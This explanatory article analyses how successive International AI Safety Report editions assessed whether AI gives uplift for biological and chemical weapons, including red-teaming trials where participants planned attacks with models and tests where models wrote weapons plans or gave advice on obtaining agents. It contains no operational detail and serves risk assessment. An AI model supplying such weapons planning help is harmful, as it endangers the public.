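# Biological and chemical weapons evidence in the International AI Safety Report, 2024–2026

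## The report, its editions and the question of uplift

The International AI Safety Report reviews published research on general-purpose AI, which can do a wide range of tasks and includes the models behind ChatGPT. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it. The British government commissions it, and about thirty countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominate experts to comment on the drafts. An interim edition came out in May 2024, followed by full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Two shorter Key Updates came out in late 2025.

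Each edition has a section on whether AI helps people develop biological weapons, and the two full editions also cover chemical weapons. The evidence is uneven. It includes a few trials with human participants, a larger number of test scores, AI companies' statements about their own products, and some findings that governments and companies keep private. How reliable the conclusions are depends partly on how the report gathers this evidence and partly on what it means by "help".

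### From Bletchley Park to a standing report

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, had proposed a "State of AI Science" report a week earlier. *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) traces the idea to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that reviews climate research.

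The countries at the summit, including China and the United States, agreed to support the project. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks of Frontier AI* (2023) sets out the agreed terms. The report would summarise the best existing research on the most capable models and identify priorities for further research, without producing new material or recommending policy. Britain would provide the secretariat, and the first report would come out before the next summit.

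The report's editions were tied to international AI summits. Bengio's team presented the interim edition in Seoul in May 2024 and the first full edition in Paris in February 2025, and prepared the second for the India summit in 2026. Britain has agreed to keep providing the secretariat until the participating countries agree on a long-term international host.

### Who decides what

The rules come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which officials drew up for the first report. They give the Chair the final say over the scope, the choice of writers and the content, including the wording. The Chair also appoints senior advisers to guide the writers. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers, most of them from universities and research institutes. Outside specialists read the early drafts. The advisers, the country-nominated panel, companies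 and civil society groups then read a consolidated draft.

Members of that panel, the Expert Advisory Panel, give feedback on drafts and should meet at least twice for each report. If they cannot agree, the Chair decides, and a member who still objects may have the objection noted in a footnote or an appendix. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the panel's contribution as technical feedback only, and their edition includes a disclaimer that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments behind it. So a finding in the report is not a position that thirty governments have adopted. The United States had a nominee from its Commerce Department on the panel for both earlier editions but is not among the countries listed in the 2026 edition.

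The secretariat's staff work at the UK AI Security Institute (the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and at Mila, the Montreal research institute to which Bengio belongs. They convene the panel, collate its comments, coordinate the resulting edits, and advise the Chair on making the text suitable for policymakers.

The UK government states on its web page for the January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), that neither industry nor government influenced the content. This should be read narrowly, to mean that the writers made the final decisions about the text, because companies do comment on drafts. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all reviewed the 2026 edition, whose section on weapons relies in part on what those three companies published about their own models. The writers adopted reviewers' comments where they thought it appropriate.

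### Rules on evidence

The writers run no experiments, so they can only report a gap where research is missing. *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), the interim edition of May 2024, did not assess chemical, radiological or nuclear risks because there was too little scientific work on them. This omission reflected the state of the literature and was not a finding that the risks were low.

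The rules allow sources that have not been peer reviewed, since the field moves faster than journals do. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) listed other signs of a good source, including that it describes its methods clearly, deals with objections in good faith and is open about its limitations. Allowing such sources matters a good deal for evidence on biological weapons, much of which comes from system cards, the technical documents that companies publish alongside new models.

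The International AI Safety Report puts an asterisk beside a reference number if a for-profit AI company published the source, or if at least half of a preprint's authors work for one. The January 2025 section repeatedly cites "2*", OpenAI's system card for its o1 model. The asterisk does not indicate a source's quality or funding. In the 2026 edition, the reference for a trial with novices has no asterisk, although the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, jointly funded the trial.

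The writers also stop adding evidence some weeks before publication. For the January 2025 edition, the cutoff was 5 December 2024. Before that edition came out, OpenAI shared early test results for a much stronger model, o3, and Bengio added a note at the front to remind readers that AI had become more capable since the writing ended. The 2026 edition uses evidence published before December 2025, so it omits trials published in 2026.

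The Key Updates are meant to shorten this delay. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) explain in the foreword to the First Key Update to the *International AI Safety Report* that AI changes too quickly for a single yearly publication. The Second Key Update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) focuses on safeguards and mentions biological weapons mainly as the reason three companies had tightened theirs.

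| Text | Date | Section on these weapons | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition | May 2024 | "Dual use science risks" | Biological risks only |
| First full edition | January 2025 | "Biological and chemical attacks" | Biological and chemical weapons; nuclear and radiological ones in passing |
| First Key Update | October 2025 | "Biological risk" | New capabilities since January 2025 and their effect on several risks |
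| Second Key Update | November 2025 | None | Technical safeguards and risk management |
| Second full edition | February 2026 | "Biological and chemical risks" | Biological and chemical weapons, within a report limited to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI |

The editions use similar headings, but their definition of general-purpose AI changed. The interim edition treated models that design proteins or predict mutations as narrow tools, relevant to the risk but outside the definition. Since January 2025, the definition has included broadly capable models trained on scientific data. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that began as a predictor of protein structure, qualifies because researchers have adapted it to many other tasks. The report acknowledges substantial debate among AI researchers and biologists about where to draw the line. Stronger claims about "general-purpose AI" in a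 later edition may therefore reflect improved systems or the broader definition.

### Uplift is a comparison

The central term is uplift, which means how much better a person does a task with an AI system than with a stated baseline. The baseline is usually the internet alone, because a would-be attacker already has that. Uplift studies compare people who have the AI system with people who have only the baseline.

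If a model answers 95 out of 100 exam questions on baking correctly, its score doesn't show whether it helps anyone bake better. To find out, an experimenter could give sixty people who have never made bread a kitchen and a week each to make sourdough. All sixty could use the internet, and thirty of them, picked at random, could also use the model. If twelve people in each group made a decent loaf, there would be no sign that the model helped. Perhaps the recipes were already online and the beginners failed because they misjudged the feel of the dough. If twelve succeeded without the model and twenty-four with it, the model would have doubled the success rate.

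Now suppose twelve people succeed without the model and sixteen succeed with it. The group with the model did 13 percentage points better, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12 points worse to 38 points better. This is a null result, meaning that the difference is not statistically significant. It does not prove that the model is useless, because the data are also compatible with a model that nearly doubles the success rate.

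An estimate of uplift can depend as much on the baseline as on the model. In the glossary of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues define marginal risk as the extra risk that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. A comparison with the internet alone uses a different baseline. A company could therefore correctly report that its new model adds little to what rival models already offer, even if a trial against the internet alone correctly finds that the same model helps people a great deal.

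Laws and treaties, as well as the danger, prevent researchers from running uplift trials on actual weapons development. They instead use proxy tasks, which are harmless but resemble a step in that development. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of synthesising a pharmaceutical and culturing low-risk bacteria. Applying the results to weapons requires assuming that the harmless task is difficult in the same places as the dangerous one.

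### Why help with one stage need not yield a weapon

The January 2025 edition describes weapons development as a sequence of stages similar to those for ordinary biological and chemical products. In broad terms, people have to plan the project, acquire what it needs, produce the agent, formulate it (put it into a usable form) and release it. A project that fails at any stage fails altogether. State weapons programmes have failed in the later stages despite having budgets and trained staff, and so have companies trying to bring a medicine to market.

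A written plan is therefore weak evidence that the person holding it can carry it out. In the interim edition, Bengio had already distinguished access to information, much of which is public, from access to hands-on expertise, which people have traditionally gained through practice. At that time, no study had tested whether AI helped with practical laboratory work.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows how the effect of AI help depends on which stages it improves and by how much. If five stages must all succeed, and success at each is independent of the others, the chance of overall success is the product of the five chances. Someone with an even chance at four of the stages and a 1 in 1,000 chance at the fifth has an overall chance of 1 in 16,000. An AI system that makes planning, one of the four easier stages, certain to succeed only improves this to 1 in 8,000. But a system that raises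 the chance at the hardest stage from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 multiplies the overall chance by 100. A 20% relative improvement at each of the five stages makes overall success about two and a half times as likely.

For any study, it is useful to know which stage it covered and whether that stage was the one holding people back. Most evaluations cannot settle this. Bengio and colleagues point out that evaluations generally assess one tool at a time, whereas a real project might combine several AI systems from start to finish, and that it is unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the risk.

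### Novices and experts

AI could add to the danger by widening access, so that more people can make known weapons, or by raising capability, so that people who already have the skills can make worse weapons than before. Bengio drew this distinction in the interim edition, where he called both routes speculative. In January 2025 he applied it to two groups. Novices, typically people with a bachelor's degree or less in a relevant field, might create or obtain existing weapons. Experts, typically people with a PhD or more, might design more dangerous or more targeted ones. Experts might also make existing weapons with less effort, which could matter even though it is not strictly wider access or greater capability.

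Evaluators use the terms "novice" and "expert" inconsistently. Bengio notes that some evaluators count any member of the public as a novice, while others mean someone with a degree in a specific field. An "expert" may have a recent doctorate or decades of experience in one speciality, and some evaluators define neither term. These definitions determine how many people a result applies to. A finding that AI helps biology graduates concerns a far smaller group than a finding that it helps any member of the public.

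The two dangers also call for different evidence. The natural test for wider access is a trial in which novices work with and without the AI system, with the internet as a sensible baseline. The internet is a poor baseline for greater capability, since a specialist already has colleagues, a laboratory and existing software. A test of greater capability has to show whether the new system lets the specialist do something that all of those could not. A trial that finds no uplift among students therefore does not show whether AI helps specialists. Bengio and colleagues still say there is ongoing debate about whether AI mainly helps novices or specialists.

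## What each edition concluded

The May 2024 edition found no clear threat from general-purpose AI in biology. The January 2025 edition reported growing evidence that such AI lowered some barriers to making weapons. The 2026 edition reported that AI systems matched or beat experts on many relevant tests, but that it was unclear what these results meant for the risk.

Each full edition states its conclusion in an executive summary near the front, in a box of "key information" at the head of the section on weapons, and in the section itself. A minister or journalist may read no further than the box. The wording varies between these places, sometimes enough to change the meaning, and the headline version is not always the more alarming one.

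### May 2024: no clear current threat

In a box in the interim edition, Bengio wrote that general-purpose AI systems for biological uses "do not present a clear current threat", and that future threats were hard to assess and rule out. The few available studies gave no clear evidence that AI helped malicious people obtain pathogens more than the internet did. The executive summary has a similar sentence about biological and other weapons: "There is no strong evidence that current general-purpose AI systems pose this risk."

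The section supports reading "no clear threat" to mean that too few researchers had looked for a threat for anyone to tell, rather than that they had looked and found none. In it, Bengio called AI's effect on a malicious person's access to information "unclear", the evidence from the few existing studies "mixed", and the methods for measuring uplift new and limited. The section's closing paragraph repeats "unclear" for the life sciences as a whole.

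The interim edition's headline was only a little more reassuring than the text below it, because the box also included the caveat that there was too little public research to judge whether near-term advances would help an attacker, for example with problems in the laboratory.

On future capabilities, experts agreed that systems able to take in images and video would be better at helping with laboratory problems as they arose, though nobody had tested this. They disagreed about how much more general-purpose AI could help with such problems than an internet search. In the executive summary, Bengio added that researchers had scarcely assessed future large-scale threats.

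### January 2025: lower barriers, unclear effect

The first full edition opens with a much stronger claim. It says in the box that "growing evidence" shows AI advancing useful science while "lowering some barriers to chemical and biological weapons development for both novices and experts". The next point says that the real-world impact on developing and using weapons "remains unclear". Both can be true because a better plan removes only one of several barriers, and the report notes that substantial expertise and resources were still necessary.

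The report makes the evidence seem stronger in some places than in others. According to the box, the new language models produce instructions that "surpass plans written by experts with a PhD". According to the executive summary, a system "sometimes" did better than human experts with internet access. The section reports that in a test by OpenAI, raters judged its o1 model's plans superior to the experts' plans 72% of the time. That is more often than "sometimes" suggests, but less consistent than the unqualified "surpass" implies.

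The claim about novices has less evidence behind it than the claim about experts, although the phrase "for both novices and experts" treats the two groups equally. Bengio cited tests in which language models helped novices pull public information together and plan faster than they could with the internet alone, but a range of earlier models had not significantly improved plans. OpenAI had not assessed how useful o1 was to novices. Nobody had published an evaluation of novices doing laboratory work under a model's instruction, which left the credibility of the risk "an area of substantial debate".

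The box partly corrects the impression in its next sentence, which describes the plans' practical utility for novices as uncertain. The strong claim also appears early in the section itself, where Bengio wrote that the evidence suggests general-purpose AI "amplifies weapons risks" by helping novices create or access existing weapons. The qualifications come later in the section. Throughout this edition, the general statements are stronger than the detailed paragraphs that support them.

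The executive summary is more careful than either. It says recent systems have "some ability" to give instructions and troubleshooting guidance for known weapons, but that an attacker would still need resources and expertise. The key findings at the front note that OpenAI had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Bengio also recorded wide disagreement among experts about a group of emerging risks that includes biological attacks. Some thought these risks were decades away, while others thought general-purpose AI could cause harm on the scale of whole societies within a few years.

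In the January 2025 box, Bengio also stated that rapid advances on risk-related tests were making it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". The interim edition had found such threats hard to rule out because few people had studied them, and test results now added to the difficulty.

### The Chair's note on o3

Bengio added a note at the front of the January 2025 edition about OpenAI's o3 model, whose early results arrived after the writing had finished. The results covered programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning, and on some of the tests o3 outperformed many, but not all, human experts. The note reports no test of o3 on biological weapons.

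Bengio's note on o3 bears on biology indirectly. He pointed out that earlier advances in science and programming had already produced more evidence for risks such as biological attacks. He also wrote that o3's abilities might help with protection, and that no information yet confirmed or ruled out major new or immediate risks. A footnote in the box on biological and chemical attacks refers readers to the note, while the boxes on reliability and bias have no such footnote.

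The note therefore left the January conclusion unchanged but warned that it was based on older models. The 2026 edition's main example of expert-level performance was a newer model, o3, which outperformed 94% of the specialists tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. The test measured advice on laboratory problems, so it still does not show what a novice could do with that advice.

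### October and November 2025: a strong headline and a silent one

The first of the two short updates has the widest gap between headline and text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the box on risks in *International AI Safety Report First Key Update* that AI capabilities "are uplifting both biological and cyber threats while also strengthening defenses". This claim is about the present, but they began the section on biological risk with preliminary evaluations indicating that AI systems "could soon assist users to develop biological weapons", and described the evidence as "limited and contested".

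Bengio and colleagues then cautioned that many of the studies lacked peer review or independent replication, that AI's help varied across the stages of weapons development, and that there was still significant debate about whether current systems would substantially assist a realistic attacker. They also wrote that some specialised skills that had kept weapons out of reach "may" spread more widely as AI automated parts of research. These passages do not establish that anyone's ability to make a biological weapon had already risen.

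One likely cause of the mismatch is that a single verb covers two subjects with very different evidence. On cyberattacks, Bengio and colleagues could cite companies' reports that criminals and state-linked groups were already using AI, along with Europol's account of malicious models for sale or use online. They had no comparable cases for biology, so "uplifting" fairly summarizes the cyber evidence but overstates the biological evidence. "Uplift" also has a technical meaning in this field, so a reader could think the box reports a trial result.

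The highlights on the opening pages of the same update make no claim about uplift. They mention only that several leading developers had added safeguards, as a precaution, against misuse of their models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The box makes a claim about threats, but only the section explains how uncertain that claim was.

The November update, *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), does not assess whether AI helps people make these weapons. It leaves biology out of the highlights and raises it in the introduction as a reason for stronger safeguards. According to the update, three companies had adopted extra protections because their tests "could not rule out the possibility" that new models might help create biological weapons. This simplifies the October update's account, in which only Anthropic and OpenAI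 had given that kind of reason, while Google DeepMind had reported that its model's technical knowledge was enough to count as an early warning sign.

The November update is indirectly relevant to the risk. Bengio and colleagues found important gaps in the evidence on whether safeguards work in practice, and estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that lag also holds for biological knowledge, a capability that a company restricts with safeguards today could be available without them fairly soon. Bengio and colleagues did not draw this conclusion about biology.

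### February 2026: expert-level scores, uncertain risk

In a box in the second full edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "match or exceed expert performance" on many benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks for scoring AI) that cover knowledge useful for developing biological weapons. They added that "substantial uncertainty remains" about how such capabilities affect risk in practice. They attributed this uncertainty to the material barriers to producing a weapon and the difficulty of running uplift studies.

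This box matches its section better than the boxes of 2025 did. Under the subheading "Relevant capabilities have improved but evidence of real-world uplift is mixed", Bengio and colleagues described a recent trial in which systems without safeguards gave substantial help with proxy tasks for acquiring a weapon. They contrasted it with earlier trials that found small or no effects, but added that those trials were small, may have had unrepresentative participants, and became outdated quickly as models improved.

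Further down, in a paragraph on what had changed since January 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that controlled studies and new benchmarks suggest that AI can provide "substantially more weapons development assistance than the internet alone", though larger studies would have to confirm this. That is inconsistent with the earlier verdict of "mixed". The stronger wording is defensible if one gives most weight to the newest trial because the older ones tested weaker models. But it then rests mainly on one trial, since benchmark scores do not measure uplift.

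The executive summary puts its paragraph on biological and chemical risks under the heading "Real-world evidence for several risks is growing". Bengio and colleagues had documented actual misuse for scams, fake intimate images and cyberattacks, but the weapons paragraph contains no such cases. It covers what AI systems can explain, how developers responded, and the difficulty of judging how far material barriers still hold attackers back. The heading is literally true because it says "several risks", but a quick reader could easily assume that biology is one of them. The paragraph also leaves out the mixed results from trials, which are the most direct evidence on these risks.

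In the list of key developments near the front, Bengio and colleagues were more exact, writing that scientific advances in AI had "heightened concerns" about biological weapons. That claim describes what people fear, and the companies' decision to add safeguards supports it.

### Capability, risk and the reasons for doubt

The table separates what the writers thought AI could do, what they thought this meant for the danger, and why they were unsure, since these are easy to confuse.

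| Text | What AI could do | What this meant for risk | Main reasons for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interim edition, May 2024 | Growing knowledge of biology; some ability to design and troubleshoot experiments | No clear current threat | Too few studies, with new and limited methods |
| First full edition, January 2025 | Weapons plans that raters often preferred to those of PhD holders; better protein design | Some barriers lower; real-world effect unclear | Secrecy, bans on testing, weak evaluations |
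| First Key Update, October 2025 | Better laboratory troubleshooting than most specialists tested; automation of parts of research | Could soon assist users; debate about realistic attackers | Little peer review or independent replication |
| Second Key Update, November 2025 | No new assessment | Possible misuse is a reason for precaution | Companies' tests could not exclude it |
| Second full edition, February 2026 | Expert-level performance or better on many tests | Evidence of uplift mixed; effect on risk uncertain | Test results are hard to turn into risk estimates |

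Each assessment claimed greater AI capability than the last, but the claimed risk did not rise every time. It rose most between May 2024 and January 2025, when the wording changed from "no clear current threat" to "growing evidence" of lower barriers. In a box in the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems can give guidance that helps malicious actors get past technical and regulatory obstacles. In the main text, they wrote that AI systems "can lower existing expertise barriers" and attributed to "some experts" the view that AI makes weapons development somewhat easier than the internet alone does. The claim about barriers is about as strong as it was in the first full edition, despite much higher test scores and one trial with a substantial effect.

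Some differences in wording between editions may come from the drafting, since the 2026 edition had new lead writers, Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl, and a new format. A softer or stronger phrase is weak evidence that the underlying research changed unless the studies cited have changed too.

The body text of both the May 2024 and February 2026 editions uses the word "mixed", but the studies behind it changed. The 2024 edition described a handful of studies about access to information. By 2026, a newer trial with more capable models had produced a positive result, in contrast to the older null results. That result will look like part of a change over time if later trials with strong models also find large effects, and like an exception if they find none.

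The main reason for doubt changed with each edition, but the earlier reasons remained. In the interim edition it was a shortage of studies. In January 2025 Bengio put secrecy and bans on testing first, but also listed the difficulty of judging the overall risk from tools tested in isolation. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues treated that difficulty as the main one, placing the primary gaps in "translating demonstrated capabilities into risk estimates", and kept a separate box on treaties, national security law and classified data.

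These reasons for uncertainty call for different remedies. More trials would help with a shortage of studies, but they would not help outside readers if governments and companies kept the results private. In that case, officials with access might be less uncertain than the published text suggests. Even a complete set of test scores would not show who wants such a weapon, which stage is stopping them, or whether AI helps with that stage. Anyone who cites the report's "uncertainty" as a reason to wait or to act should say which of these reasons for uncertainty they mean.

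The writers also changed how they used the absence of evidence. In the May 2024 executive summary, they used the lack of strong evidence that AI posed the risk as reassurance. In the texts of late 2025 and 2026, they used the companies' lack of evidence that their models were safe as a reason for precaution. Both are reasonable responses to incomplete information, but the first depends on whether anyone has shown that AI helps attackers, and the second on whether anyone has shown that it does not. This change can make the risk seem to have grown even where the evidence that AI helps attackers has not.

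### Outside readings

*Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post published the same day as the 2026 edition, described the previous year as a "fundamental shift" in AI's relationship with biological research. This has some support as a claim about research. Bengio and colleagues reported AI "co-scientists" that could meaningfully support leading researchers and rediscover unpublished findings, agents that could operate both biological software and laboratory equipment, and the first AI-generated design of a whole genome, for a virus that infects bacteria.

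Even so, "fundamental" is a strong word for this shift. The January 2025 edition already covered automated laboratories that ran rounds of experiments without human intervention, and Bengio expected AI agents to take on a larger role in them. Much of what the later edition describes is that expectation coming true. The word also describes the research better than the risk, because the 2026 verdict on uplift is "mixed" and the effect on risk remains substantially uncertain. The writers said they could not conclude from the shift in research that the danger had shifted too.

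Fattahi (2026), a summary published the next day under the title *International AI Safety Report 2026*, listed among the "critical risk findings" that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have misuse potential. Bengio and colleagues attributed this figure to one study, which rated 23% of the highest-performing tools as having *high* misuse potential because of dangerous capabilities and accessibility. Without "high", the finding is almost uninformative, since a great many useful tools in biology have some potential for misuse. The summary also gives the finding more prominence than Bengio and colleagues did, as they included it in neither the box nor the executive summary's paragraph on these weapons.

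The 23% figure also concerns specialised tools trained on biological data, so it doesn't measure how much a chatbot helps a novice. Fattahi described the whole report as backed by over 30 countries, but that backing applies to the project, not to each finding.

Whether the editions overstated or understated the risk depends on which sentence one takes as the verdict. The best evidence of overstatement is the October 2025 box, because its word "uplifting" goes further than the section the box introduces. The January 2025 phrase about novices is a milder case. The interim headline, "no clear current threat", understated how little anyone knew and how soon a verdict on "current" systems would be out of date. Growing evidence of lower barriers followed within eight months, but the later edition did not find that the earlier one had misjudged the models of its day. Bengio still reported that a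 range of those models had given no significant improvement over plans made with the internet alone. The main new result came from o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024.

### After February 2026

Bengio has since co-chaired a separate project, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 members prepared a preliminary report for a UN meeting in Geneva in July 2026. *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters account carried by The Standard, quotes a passage on AI's "potential use as a destructive tool" but does not single out biology. In it, Bengio says science cannot guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or through malicious users. His comment puts the burden of proof on showing safety, as the companies' precautionary statements had done.

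Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news report, does mention biological threats in a list of things AI could be used for. The list also includes fraud and cyberattacks, where misuse is already well documented, so readers can infer little from it about the strength of the evidence on biology. Neither account gives a finding on uplift. The panel plans a fuller report for 2027.

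## Early trials that found no significant uplift

In 2024, the American research institute RAND and the AI companies OpenAI and Meta each published a trial of whether AI helps people plan a biological attack. Some participants had an AI model and others had only the internet. None of the trials found a statistically significant difference between the two groups.

These results are the best evidence for the view that AI adds little to what an attacker can already find online. The International AI Safety Report cited such trials in every full edition but gave them less weight over time. Whether that was fair depends on how small an effect the trials could have detected and how well a result for GPT-4, a 2023 model, applies to its successors.

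### Who took part and what they did

The interim edition's bibliography identifies the first two trials. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024) is by Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND. *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is by Patwardhan, Liu, Markov and colleagues, for OpenAI. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. The January 2025 edition adds *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report on a family of open-weight models. The two references beside it appear to be the RAND and OpenAI trials again, as do the two "previous uplift studies" in the 2026 edition, one of which has the asterisk for company research.

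*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) compared the RAND and OpenAI trials with two other exercises. All of them used red-teaming, in which participants play the attacker. RAND's 45 participants had varying experience with biology and LLMs, and they worked in groups. RAND randomly assigned each group to use the internet with or without an LLM. The attack plans from groups with an LLM did not score significantly higher.

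Every RAND group that had an LLM also had internet access, so the value of an LLM on its own remains unclear, as Peppin and colleagues point out. This gap matters little for security, since a real attacker would have both.

OpenAI's trial was more than twice as large, with 100 participants. Half had a doctorate in biology and half were undergraduates, to represent different kinds of attacker. OpenAI found that GPT-4 gave no statistically significant uplift over internet access.

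Bengio did not report a separate result for Meta's trial, and said only that the models in all three trials brought "no significant improvement" over plans made with the internet alone. Peppin and colleagues left Meta out of their comparison but included a 2023 exercise by Soice, Rocha, Cordova and colleagues, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, and the tests Anthropic reported for its Claude 3 models in 2024.

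| Exercise | Participants | Comparison with the internet? | Models | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soice and colleagues, 2023 | 9 to 12 undergraduates | No | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bard, FreedomGPT | Potential for uplift |
| RAND, 2024 | 45, with varied expertise | Yes | Not specified | No statistically significant uplift |
| OpenAI, 2024 | 50 with a PhD in biology, 50 undergraduates | Yes | GPT-4 | No statistically significant uplift |
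| Anthropic, 2024 | Not specified | Yes | Claude 3 | "Minor uplift", significance unclear |

Anthropic reported minor uplift in its Claude 3 tests. The report is vague and therefore poor evidence, but it is still a reason not to describe the early results as unanimous. Peppin and colleagues write above their version of this table that every study with an internet comparison found a non-significant increase, yet they list the significance of Anthropic's result as unclear. Bengio's sentence about "no significant improvement" does not cite the Claude 3 tests.

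The comparison also gives no effect sizes or margins of error. Without them, "no statistically significant uplift" could describe a trial where the two groups did equally well, or one where the group with AI did clearly better but was too small for anyone to rule out luck.

### How large an effect such a trial can miss

Statistical power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size, if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means a trial would miss a real effect of that size one time in five.

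An even split of OpenAI's 50 specialists gives 25 people with GPT-4 and 25 without, and the same goes for the students. With *n* people in each group and the usual 5% threshold for significance, the smallest difference between two averages that a trial has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and the 0.84 from the 80% target, and the square root reflects how averages become more precise as groups grow. For 25 people in each group, the answer is about 0.8.

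A difference of 0.8 standard deviations is large. If graders marked each plan out of 10 and the marks had a standard deviation of 2, the difference would be 1.6 marks, enough for about 79% of the people with AI to beat the average person without it. The trial would probably miss a much smaller effect.

| True effect of AI | In marks out of 10 | Chance of detecting it with 25 per group | People needed per group for an 80% chance |
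|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 standard deviations | 0.4 | 11% | 394 |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 1.0 | 41% | 64 |
| 0.8 standard deviations | 1.6 | 79% | 26 |

Pooling the specialists and students would give 50 people per group and lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.57 standard deviations. But a pooled average could hide a difference between them, and whether AI helps novices more than experts is one of the main questions. Testing many outcomes makes effects harder to detect. With 25 people per group, comparing the groups on ten separate scores and tightening the significance threshold to account for this would raise the smallest detectable effect to just over 1 standard deviation.

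RAND's trial had 45 participants, but they wrote joint plans in groups, so the sample size was the number of plans and the trial had less statistical power than if each person had written their own. If they worked in threes, for example, they would have produced 15 plans. Comparing eight plans with seven gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of roughly 1.6 standard deviations, which is very large.

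A trial that finds no significant difference can still rule out a large one. With the same marking scheme and 25 people per group, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about plus or minus 1.1 marks. If the group with AI averaged half a mark more, the data would be compatible with anything from AI lowering marks by 0.6 to AI raising them by 1.6. A reader could reasonably conclude that the model did not raise the average by 3 marks, but not that it had no effect.

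Several null results together are stronger evidence against uplift than a single one. If AI gave an uplift of 0.8 standard deviations, three independent trials with 25 people per group would all fail to detect it only about 1% of the time. If the uplift were 0.5 standard deviations, all three would fail to detect it about 20% of the time. Three null results would therefore be strong evidence against a very large effect but rather weak evidence against a moderate one.

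The RAND, OpenAI and Anthropic trials were not fully independent. Peppin and colleagues note that the same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three. A weakness in how it designed tasks or judged answers could have affected all of them.

Average scores can also hide the outcome that matters most for security, which is how many people produce a workable plan. Suppose a plan needs 8 marks to be workable, and people with only the internet average 4. If marks follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of those people would reach 8. If AI raised the average by one mark, about 6.7% would. The share of workable plans would nearly triple, but a trial with 25 people per group would have only a 41% chance of detecting any difference in the average. Counting workable plans directly would not help much, because the expected number in each group would be below two.

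### From "mixed" evidence to outdated evidence

In May 2024 Bengio wrote that "current evidence is mixed" on whether AI gives people better access to dangerous information than existing resources do, citing only the RAND and OpenAI trials. Both trials had null results, so "inconclusive" would have been more accurate and closer to the wording of the box at the head of the section. "Mixed" would fit if OpenAI's participants did slightly better with GPT-4 and RAND's did not. The 2026 edition's description of earlier trials as finding "no or small" effects may reflect a difference like this.

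The January 2025 International AI Safety Report was more definite about what the trials had found, describing "no significant improvement", and moved on from them more quickly. Its next sentence begins with "However" and turns to the raters who preferred the o1 model's plans to those of PhD holders.

Trials against an internet baseline measure whether people do better with AI than without it. The o1 test instead compared text written by a model with text written by specialists, and no participant had to use the model to complete a task. Because it measured something different, it cannot overturn the null results.

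The o1 result is indirect evidence about uplift. If a model can write a better plan than a specialist, a novice who asks for one may get a better plan than they could have put together from the internet. For that to count as uplift, the novice must be able to get the plan out of the model, notice any serious mistakes in it and follow it. The raters must also have judged the plans on substance rather than polish. The null trials tested some of these conditions, since their participants had to ask their own questions and use the answers. The o1 result is a good reason to repeat those trials with a stronger model.

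Bengio also overstated what one of the older results showed. He wrote that at the time of the interim edition, lab plans generated by LLMs "showed no significant improvement" over those compiled from the internet. He appears to be referring to the RAND trial, in which participants planned attacks with or without an LLM's help. That is quite different from testing laboratory instructions written by a model.

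The biology section of the First Key Update, from October 2025, does not describe any of the earlier trials that found no significant uplift.

The trials came back in February 2026 with three objections attached: small samples, potentially unrepresentative participants and outdated models.

The objection to sample size is sound, as the calculations above show, because small trials tend to miss real effects. They also tend to exaggerate the effects they do find. If AI truly raised marks by 1 point, a trial with 25 people per group would reach significance only when the measured difference exceeded 1.1 points, so every significant result would overstate the benefit.

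The bias from unrepresentative participants is harder to predict. A real attacker might be more motivated than a study participant and have months to work, which would allow more time to benefit from AI but also more time to search without it. Some attackers would know less biology than OpenAI's undergraduates, and some would know more than its specialists. These differences make every trial's result less certain in both directions, so they are not a reason to think that the true uplift was larger than the early trials found.

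### A claim about speed

Just before the null results, the January 2025 edition makes a claim that seems to contradict them. Bengio wrote that tests show LLMs help novices pull information together, "allowing them to develop plans faster than with the internet alone". The source, reference 391, appears to be the 2023 exercise by Soice and colleagues, in which students asked for guidance on obtaining dangerous agents. The same section also cites 391 for the advice LLMs can give about buying DNA, which fits that exercise.

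In that exercise, three groups of three or four students with no scientific training used several chatbots to see how far they could get in planning an attack. Soice and colleagues concluded that LLMs would make agents capable of causing a pandemic accessible to many people, including some with little laboratory experience.

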